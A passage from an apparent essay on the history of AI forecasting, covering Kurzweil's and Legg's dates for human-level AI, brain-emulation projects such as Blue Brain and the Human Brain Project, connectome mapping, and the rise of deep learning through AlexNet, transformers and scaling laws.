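| Detailed simulations of all brain regions | Late 2020s | Blueprint |
| Computer that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Both |
| Singularity | About 2045 | Benchmark, with the software assumed |

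The singularity is Kurzweil's term for a period of technical change so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. AI Impacts reconstructed how he dated it. In the early 2030s, the world would spend about $10¹² a year on computing, and $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. Each year's new machines would therefore add 10²⁶ calculations per second, about Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, and a year's new machines would have a billion times the power of all human brains. This requires computing power per dollar to double 30 times in about 15 years, or once every six months, compared with once a year in 2001. The calculation leaves out neuroscience because Kurzweil expected the software to exist already.

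The 2029 date depends much more on neuroscience, and the evidence for that part is weak. Kurzweil relied on the yearly doubling of scanning resolution and brain data, and argued that working models followed soon after. But resolution and database size measure how much researchers can observe, and he had no measure of how much they understood. AI Impacts objected that he never measured the software's progress in years, so nobody could tell whether it would be ready when the hardware was. His scanning method also relied on tiny robots that would arrive around 2030, too late for his own schedule.

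In 2001 Kurzweil called reverse engineering the brain the "most compelling" route to the software, but he also described others, so he did not hold the strict blueprint claim. One alternative was to train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. He expected that computers would read with understanding by the 2010s and that people could then have them read all the world's books, magazines and journals. He gave this idea one paragraph and brain scanning several pages.

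Around the same time, in *The Singularity*, a talk published by Edge, Kurzweil acknowledged that the hardware date was widely accepted but the software date was "more controversial". He has still kept to 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly named it as the year when an AI will do everything a human can do, which is much more than passing the Turing test.

### The argument over the genome

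Critics publicly challenged the software date in August 2010. Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010) reported Kurzweil's view that reverse engineering the brain might be two decades away. Other reports mistakenly said one decade, and PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, replied to that version. But Myers was more concerned with how Kurzweil had estimated the size of the task.

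Kurzweil started from the genome, which contains the brain's inherited design. Its 3 billion base pairs take two bits each to record, which makes 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes by his count. Much of this is repetitive, and he estimated that compression would reduce it to 50 million bytes. About half of that describes the brain, and he equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

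Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise false. In his view, the genome is a set of molecular tools and rules for using them, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another during development. His example was RHEB, a small protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's compression would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB affects cell growth by interacting with several other proteins, which biologists learned from experiments and could not have deduced from the sequence. Myers concluded that anyone who wanted to build a brain from the genome would first have to simulate all of development.

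Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed building a brain from the genome. He had used the genome to rebut people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain is highly repetitive. The cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, contains a module of four types of neuron repeated about ten billion times, and he thought the cortex had a more complex one repeated about a billion times.

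Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, quoted this reply and rejected it. He argued that a process can start with a small amount of information and gain more from later events, so the initial amount does not limit the complexity of the result. Similarly, counting the transistors in an Intel processor does not show how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on it. He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but argued that every neuron differs in shape and connections, that the genome does not specify those differences, and that a cortex built from identical modules would not work.

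Kurzweil and Myers disagreed less on this point than their tone suggests. Kurzweil had written in 2001 that a brain's complexity grows more than ten-million-fold as it interacts with the world, so he agreed that most of the information in an adult brain comes from outside the genome. A builder needs to know where that information comes from. If neurons come to differ mainly through learning, a machine with the right learning rules could acquire the differences itself, as Bostrom had hoped. If the important differences arise from chemical interactions in the embryo, a builder has to find another way to produce them. Neither Kurzweil nor Myers settled which is the case. Even if the brain has a short description, that description can be hard to find. Biologists already had the sequence of the human genome in 2010, but nobody could read the brain's design from it.

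Myers's objection to the date was stronger. He pointed out that Kurzweil had not measured how much researchers knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how quickly they were learning it. Without those numbers, Kurzweil could not derive a date from exponential growth. If knowledge doubled every year, researchers who had 1% of what they needed in 2010 would have the rest in under seven years, but researchers who had a millionth would need about 20. Myers thought researchers had learned only a small part of what they needed, though he offered no measurement either.

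Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) took a position between them. It argued that Kurzweil was broadly right about technological progress but too selective in his examples, and that a general trend probably could not predict any single technology. It also argued that neuroscience might not follow Kurzweil's curve, because researchers keep finding further levels of complexity as they learn more about the brain. The amount they need to know may therefore grow along with the amount they know.

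### Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, who came to neuroscience from AI, was working among neuroscientists at University College London in 2009. His annual blog post on predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), explained how the year had changed his thinking. He gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as the mean of his probability distribution, with 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

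Legg plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years and predicted about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He gave no figure for the brain's computing power, but IBM was due to finish a machine of 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, Kurzweil's 2001 figure for the brain, in little more than a year. A personal computer with two good graphics cards already reached about 10¹³. Legg concluded that a lack of computing power was probably no longer what prevented general AI, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More power would still help, since it would speed up the search and make less efficient algorithms usable. But when machines are about to pass the brain's estimated computing power, that estimate can't be used to predict how much longer the software will take.

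For the software, Legg divided the brain into two parts. He thought neuroscientists already had a good idea of how it learns from reward. The evidence pointed to temporal difference learning, in which a learner adjusts its predictions of reward whenever a later prediction disagrees with an earlier one. AI researchers already used several versions of this method, and the remaining question was which one the brain used. When he asked leading experts whether they would understand the brain's reinforcement learning within ten years, they said they largely did already.

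Legg expected much less from research on the cortex. Neuroscientists would soon have detailed wiring diagrams, but he doubted that these would explain much by themselves, and researchers had little ability to watch the cortex at work. He suspected that for at least the next five years this research would not be much use to people building general AI. He guessed instead that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years. His candidates included deep belief networks, which are layered neural networks that can learn the structure of data without being told the right answers. Legg thus relied on neuroscience for one component and expected engineers to invent the other. He was following the research closely, and three years before the date Bostrom had guessed for the discovery of the brain's basic principles, he saw no sign that work on the cortex would reveal them in time.

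In the comments, Legg described neuroscience as a source of hints. For example, if the brain uses reinforcement learning, a working design can use it too. Each hint reduces the number of designs researchers need to consider. This approach is closer to borrowing ideas from the brain than to reverse engineering it, and it makes the forecast date less dependent on any particular discovery.

Carl Shulman also commented on the post, objecting to the narrow range. He wrote that other people with similar knowledge disagreed, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before giving 90% probability to a period of 18 years. Shulman mentioned Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and the mind, who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and general AI, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted they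 were probably not a fair sample.

The neuroscience Legg learned in 2009 had little effect on his date. He wrote that he had predicted 2025 for the previous ten years, and that the average was now 2028 because he had worked through his probabilities more systematically. In the October 2023 podcast interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him how he had arrived at such a forecast before the rise of deep learning. Legg traced it to about 2001, when he read Kurzweil's earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He concluded from it that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He thought researchers would very likely find algorithms able to use more of both, because the growth would reward them for doing so. He calculated that in the 2020s it should become possible to train a system on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime,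 and he expected this to lead to general AI.

The human benchmark in this account is a quantity of data rather than a number of operations, and Legg applied it to training. The account contains no neuroscience. It is also a recollection from more than 20 years later, and the 2009 post does not mention a lifetime of data. Still, in both accounts the date came before the neuroscience. Legg took ideas for the design from the brain, but his date came mostly from trends in computing and a belief that someone would find algorithms to exploit them.

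He has hardly changed the forecast since. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025), he gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and referred listeners to his blog of 2009. He defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He expected full AGI, which would also cover the most exceptional human achievements, three to six years later. In 2011 he had described his distribution as log-normal, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with its peak at 2025 and its average at 2028. That curve reaches even odds at about 2027.

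Legg still uses the brain in both ways, but for purposes other than predicting when general AI will arrive. In 2023 he compared the slowly changing weights of a language model to the synapses of the cortex, and said that models lacked anything like the brain's separate system for learning specific facts quickly. He expected that adding one would require engineers to change the models' design. In the 2025 episode he compared the brain's physical limits with those of a data centre. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can use 200 million. Signals in the brain travel at about 30 metres per second and have a frequency of 100 or 200 cycles per second, while those in a data centre travel at the speed of light and have a frequency of 10 billion cycles per second. He argued from these differences that machines will go far beyond human intelligence.

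## 2005 to 2026: Projects that tried to copy the brain

Bostrom and Kurzweil expected neuroscientists to work out how the brain computes, Bostrom by about 2012 and Kurzweil by the late 2020s. Several groups tried to copy the brain or find its principles. Two large European projects simulated brain tissue, the company Numenta looked for the algorithm of the cortex, and biologists mapped the wiring of whole nervous systems. By December 2026 none had produced a design for general AI. Some never aimed at AI, and the others fell short for different reasons.

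### What a faithful copy would cost to run

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power a brain emulation would need at different levels of detail. They multiplied the number of parts in the model by the FLOP needed to update one part and by the number of updates per second. At the electrical level, for example, the model divides the branches of every neuron into short segments and tracks the voltage and currents in each. A human brain would need about 10¹⁵ segments. Updating one segment would take about 1,000 FLOP, and the model would update each segment 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10²² FLOP/s. They then extrapolated computer prices to find the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power.

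| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Concentrations of chemicals inside each neuron | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
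| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The levels of detail that most participants in their workshop favoured need 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, while Carlsmith's range for matching the brain's abilities ends at 10¹⁷. A forecaster who thinks general AI requires a faithful copy of the brain must therefore expect to wait longer for the hardware than one who thinks a program with the same abilities is enough. Adding the voltages inside each neuron to the simulation multiplies the requirement by 10,000, which delays the hardware by 14 years on the faster trend and 26 years on the slower one.

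The supercomputer dates were too early. For 2008 the roadmap cites Roadrunner at Los Alamos, which cost far more than $1 million. Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard speed test, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. The figure for firing neurons also looks low, because the numbers listed beside it (10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP and 1,000 updates a second) multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

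Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if simulating the brain's electrical activity is enough, and that simple mammals could be emulated one or two decades sooner. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) simulated many random scenarios for computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience, and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if it is feasible at all. Both forecasts allowed far more time than the best-known project in the field did.

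### The Blue Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), started the Blue Brain Project in 2005. In July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and he promised to send a hologram to talk to the audience if he succeeded. Ten years after the talk, Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* (2019) noted that he had not simulated a human brain.

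The project's best-known result, published six years after the talk, was a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a young rat (Markram, Muller and colleagues, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, 2015). The model contains about 31,000 neurons, roughly one three-millionth of the number in a human brain. The team sorted them into 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour. The model has nearly 40 million synapses, according to EPFL's *A major proof of concept for brain simulation* (2015).

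Nobody had mapped the wiring of this tissue, so the team had to infer it. They recorded a sample of real neurons and placed digital versions in the model at realistic densities. An algorithm could form a synapse where the branches of two cells came close together, within limits set by measured synapse counts. The team reported that the simulated activity reproduced the results of experiments on tissue samples and living animals, and that they had not tuned the parameters to fit those results.

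A later version of the model covered 36 cubic millimetres, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, January 2026) describes its physiology and experiments. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed an earlier version of this work and found that the model's spontaneous activity resembled that of a living brain. It also found that simulated whisker movements produced realistic responses within milliseconds, and that switching off selected neurons had effects like those in animals. But the modelling team had used two of its five simulated experiments to calibrate the model, and some of the tests were based on regions of the cortex other than the one it represents.

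Yves Frégnac, a French cognitive scientist, objected that the method produces wiring that is only statistically realistic. Many combinations of settings can produce similar overall activity, so a match with experiments does not show that the mechanisms are right, which matters to anyone hoping to extract a design. A builder of AI would also want to know how the tissue learns or recognises things, but the tests compared electrical activity.

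Blue Brain ended in 2024. In EPFL's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, the project defined success as overcoming most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. According to EPFL's *Press Resources*, it modelled a total of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. The neuron count is about that of one mouse brain and less than a thousandth of that of a human brain.

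### The Human Brain Project

Markram also founded the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 as one of its first two "flagship" research programmes. The goal in its original proposal was to build computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain" (quoted in Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*). Markram said the project could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade.

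The Human Brain Project had a planned budget of €1.19 billion over ten years, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). It eventually received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, first published in Nature in August 2023. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding.

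In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the Human Brain Project's executive committee cut much of its research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. On 7 July, 154 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which several hundred people eventually signed. They objected that the project's approach was too narrow and that its managers were neither flexible nor open. If a review did not fix these problems, they wanted the Commission to spend the money on broader neuroscience, preferably through grants to individual researchers. They also pledged not to apply for the projects that European countries were funding alongside the Human Brain Project unless the Commission adopted their recommendations.

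The signatories objected to how the project had spent its money and chosen its goals. They did not argue that simulating a brain was impossible, and many of them built mathematical models of the brain themselves. In its reply, quoted in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the project invited the signatories to a scientific discussion and said that the letter divided the effort to understand the brain. Mediators then recommended that the project set fewer, more achievable goals and bring back cognitive neuroscience. In February 2015 the board replaced the executive committee.

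From then on, the project put more effort into shared tools. Its largest product is EBRAINS, an online platform with data, simulation software and an atlas of more than 200 brain areas. Some of its researchers built personalised brain models to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin, and recruited 356 patients in 11 French hospitals to test them. These models combine a patient's scans with equations for the activity of whole brain regions, so they are much coarser than the cell-by-cell simulation that Markram had promised.

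The project did not simulate a whole human brain. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* gives an idea of how far such models had come by 2024. Its model represented each area of one hemisphere by a patch of cortex about a millimetre across, and had 3.5 million neurons and 43 billion synapses in all. It used patterns from other species to fill gaps in the human data. The model reproduced some features of the resting brain's activity once the connections between areas were strengthened.

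Pipa and four other experts wrote the final assessment for the Commission. They praised the project for producing over 3,000 publications and 12 new companies and for exceeding 9 of its 15 performance targets. But they described its specific objective as building research infrastructure, an easier goal than emulation. They also found that linking the brain's smallest parts to behaviour "is still in its early phase" and that researchers still do not fully understand the human brain.

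Critics thought this was a poor return. Fred Wolf, a theoretical physicist who left after signing the letter, told Nature that he would expect a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, said the project had never had a list of reasonable questions to answer. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubted it would have won its funding without an absurdly ambitious goal. If he is right, forecasters should have read Markram's ten-year forecast partly as a funding pitch. Many neuroscientists rejected the date at the time.

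### Large simulations at IBM and a theory at Numenta

IBM concentrated on scale. Dharmendra Modha's group announced in 2009 that it had simulated a network of about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, roughly the size of a cat's cortex. Markram protested to IBM that the comparison was deceptive because the simulated neurons were much simpler than real ones. In 2012 the group simulated 530 billion neurons and over 100 trillion synapses, running about 1,500 times slower than real time.

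Modha's estimate for simulating a human cortex shows how much computing the simplification saved. *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* (Ganapati, about 2010) reported the estimate as at least 3.68 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and 3.2 million gigabytes of memory, for 22 billion neurons and 220 trillion synapses. That is about 170 FLOP/s and 15 bytes per synapse, and the total FLOP/s is within Carlsmith's range. The 2012 network had about five times as many neurons as a human brain, but it was a test of scale that lacked the connections and learning that make a brain useful, and it did nothing intelligent.

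Jeff Hawkins, who had made his name with the PalmPilot handheld computer, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to reverse-engineer the cortex and build machines that work on the same principles. He adopted the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's idea that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit, so understanding that circuit would explain vision, language and planning. Bostrom's hope that the brain might have only a few learning rules relied on the same assumption that the cortex is uniform.

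In Numenta's first theory, hierarchical temporal memory, the cortex learns sequences and constantly predicts what comes next. The company turned the theory into software that raises an alarm when a stream of data, such as measurements from a server, departs from the learned pattern. The product worked for this narrow job but did not rival deep learning in recognising images or producing language. From about 2019 Numenta also tried to speed up ordinary deep networks by keeping most of their units inactive at any moment, as the cortex does.

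*A Thousand Brains* (2021) presents Hawkins's second theory, that each small column of cortex learns its own models of objects and the columns vote to reach a joint answer. In 2024 Numenta started the Thousand Brains Project to build open-source software based on this idea. Numenta's record is a fair test of one theory by a small company, and the theory has not produced general AI in two decades. That record is weaker evidence about what a much larger search for the brain's principles would find.

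### Why a wiring diagram did not supply a design

A complete wiring diagram might seem to remove the need to guess the wiring, as Markram's team did, or the principles, as Hawkins did. Biologists have had one since 1986 for the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. John White and colleagues sliced several worms, photographed the slices under an electron microscope, and traced each neuron from one slice to the next with coloured pens. The work took 15 years and identified about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles, and 600 direct electrical links between cells.

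Forty years later, nobody has emulated the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues trace the difficulty to missing data. The wiring diagram shows which cells touch, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how each cell responds. Few researchers have measured the worm's ion channels, the gates that control a cell's voltage, so OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, borrowed many values from other species. Recordings of the worm's neural activity are also incomplete. In one of the largest sets, researchers filmed about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 moving worms, at fewer than two images a second.

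Some signals also travel outside the wiring diagram. In a 2023 study described in the review, Randi and colleagues used light to activate the neurons in the worm's head one by one and measured how the others responded, obtaining results for 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from those the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch.

Models of the worm have improved along with the data. OpenWorm's simulated worm can crawl, but in the version the review describes, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back. BAAIWorm (2024) sends signals both ways and reproduces a realistic zigzag movement. Another team ignored the biological details and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. Its best networks could predict the neurons' activity for up to about 20 seconds.

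Research on the worm leaves open whether biologists could find a design if they had all the data. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Atari games, because engineers know exactly how it works. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, treated three games as the chip's behaviours, and analysed the results with standard neuroscience methods.

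Jonas and Kording imitated the study of brain injuries by disabling the chip's transistors one at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Some transistors were essential to only one game, such as Donkey Kong, although they do simple, general jobs such as part of an addition. A neuroscientist using this method might wrongly conclude that they specialised in that game. Jonas and Kording then compared the switching of each transistor with the brightness of the screen. A few were strongly related to brightness, as cells in the visual cortex are to light, although none of them handles brightness directly. An analysis of the wiring diagram and a statistical summary of all the activity found real patterns, including the chip's clock signal. None of the methods revealed the chip's organisation, which includes registers for storing numbers, an arithmetic unit and a cycle for carrying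 out instructions.

The experiment is limited because a chip is much less like a brain than a worm is, three games are a narrow range of behaviour, and a neuroscientist could design cleverer experiments. But it shows that complete data and standard methods can miss the design of a system far simpler than a brain. Kurzweil's yearly doubling of brain data would therefore not have guaranteed a doubling of understanding.

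Jonas and Kording's simulation also supports a different route, copying a system without explaining its organisation. The simulation ran the games correctly because they had a full map of the chip's transistors and knew how each one behaves. As Sandberg and Bostrom had argued, emulating a brain would work the same way. The worm's modellers had the map but did not know how the parts behave.

### Flies, mice and the state of emulation

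After 2018, deep-learning software took over much of the neuron tracing that White's group had done by hand. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. In 2024 two papers presented the complete wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 130,000 to 140,000 neurons. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons, followed in 2025.

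Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model from the female map. They represented each neuron as a simple unit that fires when its input passes a threshold, set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and used the images to predict whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. They then stimulated taste and touch neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on feeding and grooming. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct, according to a review by Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu. Another group used the model to identify two circuits that make a walking fly stop.

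The fly model is better evidence that wiring diagrams are useful than anything from the worm, since a crude model with few adjustable settings predicted much of what specific circuits do. It is still far from reproducing a fly's behaviour. Most of its neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, and researchers have yet to simulate a whole fly brain with normal background activity. Its connections are also fixed, so it cannot learn. Some simulated flies walk, turn and fly convincingly, but in the best of them an artificial neural network, trained on recordings of real flies and by trial and error, controls the body.

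A mouse brain is about 5,000 times larger than a fly brain. The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It also includes recordings of activity in about 75,000 neurons, made while the same animal was alive, so researchers can compare wiring with activity. Software did most of the tracing, and by January 2025 people had checked and corrected about 1,700 of the long output fibres. The next projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. One project's plan allows five years and two microscopes, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a whole mouse brain would take 40 to 50 microscopes over the same period.

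At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain about $10 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace than those of a zebrafish. The largest map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

In November 2025 researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle reported simulating the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They built the simulation from databases of cell types and typical connections, because nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex. Blue Brain used the same approach on a smaller scale, and both projects leave doubt about whether the inferred connections are correct.

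Memory and the speed of moving data between chips now limit models as simple as these more than computing power does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a simplified neuron takes 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s, so a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single chip can supply. But the mouse model also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what the largest chips hold, and moving data between chips is slow. For 100 billion human neurons, the same range gives 3 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is less than the roadmap's figure for firing neurons, though human neurons have more synapses and would probably need more computing power each. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected processing speed to be a more serious obstacle than memory.

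The shortage of data on how neurons behave is harder to solve. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, even in the worm. In mice, light scatters too much for a microscope to see individual cells deep in the brain, so a complete recording is physically impossible with any foreseeable method. Researchers would have to use small animals to learn a rule for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure, then apply it to larger brains. They have not yet shown that such a rule exists.

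### Late, failed and untested

Defenders of these projects say the data came too late. Blue Brain inferred its wiring because nobody could yet map a piece of cortex that size, and OpenWorm began before anyone could record most of the worm's neurons. This explains well why the models fell short, but it does not excuse Markram's date, because he knew in 2009 that the data did not exist and had no measured trend from which to estimate when it would.

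They also point out that few of the projects existed to build AI. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted emulation for research and for its economic and personal effects, and some researchers hope to test drugs on simulated brains before trying them on patients. John Ngai, who directs the US government's BRAIN Initiative, argues that it is reasonable for large projects to gather data when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. By those standards the fly map and the epilepsy models are successes, but a forecaster who expected such projects to supply the software for general AI cannot count them as successes.

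Markram did not emulate the human brain on his schedule. The roadmap allowed until the middle of the century, so its final deadline has not passed, but its early stages are behind. Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that computers could already simulate many invertebrate brains, including a fruit fly's, in electrical detail. As of 2026, there is still no validated emulation of a fly or even a worm, because researchers lack the necessary biological measurements.

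Reverse engineering has also missed the early dates forecast for it. Nobody found the basic principles of the cortex by 2012, and detailed simulations of every brain region by the late 2020s now look unachievable. But nobody has tried reverse engineering on the scale of the Human Brain Project with a definite list of questions about how the brain learns and reasons. The Human Brain Project spent its first years on simulation and infrastructure and cut cognitive research when money was short, while Numenta was a small company with one line of theory. Their failures are weak evidence that the principles cannot be found, and stronger evidence that nobody could forecast when they would be found.

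No one has funded a full attempt to emulate one small animal, with its wiring, chemistry and activity all measured in the same individuals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might overtake it. Connectomics laboratories now rely on deep learning to trace neurons.

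## 2012 to 2026: How deep learning advanced without a brain design

Bostrom expected neuroscientists to find the learning rules for general AI, partly because he thought backpropagation would not work in large networks. From 2012, machine-learning researchers showed that it did work, given enough data and compute. They then built systems that recognise images, translate and write, without first needing an explanation of how the cortex does these things.

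### Two objections to backpropagation

Backpropagation became popular in the 1980s, when several research groups found that it could train networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Neuroscientists soon doubted that the brain could learn this way. Francis Crick, a discoverer of the structure of DNA who had turned to studying the brain, wrote in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that most of these networks were "unrealistic in important respects".

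*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) describes the most serious problems with backpropagation as a model of how the brain learns. Backpropagation sends the error back through the network, multiplying it at each connection by the same weight used on the forward pass. To do this, the brain would need a separate set of return connections with matching strengths, and biologists have found no such arrangement. The error would also have to travel back without changing the activity of the neurons along the way, and biologists know of no feedback mechanism that works like this.

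Crick was judging neural networks as models of the brain, and he was more hopeful about them as machines. In an interview published by Web of Stories, he said that ideas based on this more brain-like kind of computing were likely to become more and more useful, "but you can't be sure". Bostrom's doubt about scaling was an engineering objection, supported by the experience of researchers in the 1980s, who had found networks with many layers very hard to train. Together, the two objections made neuroscience seem necessary. If backpropagation failed in large networks and the brain did not use it, the brain presumably had a better method that somebody would have to discover.

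### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto showed in 2012 that the engineering objection was wrong. They entered a contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in which programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Their network, now known as AlexNet, had 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers. They trained it with backpropagation for five or six days on two graphics cards (GPUs) made for video games, going through 1.2 million images about 90 times.

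The contest measured how often the correct label was missing from a program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged seven networks, but a single network achieved 18.2%. Within a year or two most computer vision researchers had switched to deep networks, and by 2015 larger networks and better hardware had cut the error by a further factor of three.

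In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues explained that backpropagation had disappointed people in the 1980s because deep networks needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". They also recalled that the leading computer vision conference had once rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of such networks, because it gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The reviewers believed that somebody had to understand the task before a machine could do it, much as the blueprint claim requires somebody to understand the brain. AlexNet learned from examples instead. Moravec had seen the same shift in programs that read printed text.

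Krizhevsky and colleagues expected faster GPUs and larger datasets alone to improve their results, and they used the brain as a rough measure of how far they had to go. Their networks were still many orders of magnitude smaller than the part of the human visual system that recognises objects. Object recognition is a small part of intelligence, and AlexNet by itself was weak evidence that the same approach would work for language or reasoning.

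### The transformer

At the time, the leading language programs were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal summary after each word. This resembles the way a person listens, but it is slow on a GPU. A GPU is fast because it does thousands of calculations at once, and a recurrent network cannot process a word until it has finished the one before.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the word-by-word processing. Their design, the transformer, relies on an operation called attention, which lets every word in a sentence draw information directly from every other word. From each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one word with the keys of all the words, converts the results into proportions that add up to one, and uses these to take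 a weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the whole operation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The softmax function produces the proportions, and d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d keeps the numbers in a range where training works well. Backpropagation sets the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, so the network learns from data which words matter to one another.

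Vaswani and colleagues justified the transformer by the number of operations per layer, how many of them can run at the same time, and how far a signal must travel between distant words. That distance grows with sentence length in a recurrent network but is a single step in a transformer. None of these reasons concerns the brain. On a standard test of English-to-French translation, their larger model scored 41.8, against 41.3 for the best earlier combination of several networks. The new arrangement of simple operations reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of about 50, from 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to about 2.3 × 10¹⁹.

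### The scaling laws

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom had a trend for hardware and nothing comparable for software. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published a trend that connected the two in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (mostly connection weights) to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next.

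The loss fell smoothly along a power law as the models grew. With enough data, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. When the researchers split compute optimally between a larger model and more training, the loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. Ten times as much compute therefore reduced the loss by about 11%. The pattern held over a hundred-million-fold range of compute.

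The shape of the network mattered much less. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This suggested that a builder with a workable design did not need to find exactly the right one, although the comparison covered only transformers and so cannot show that all designs are equally good.

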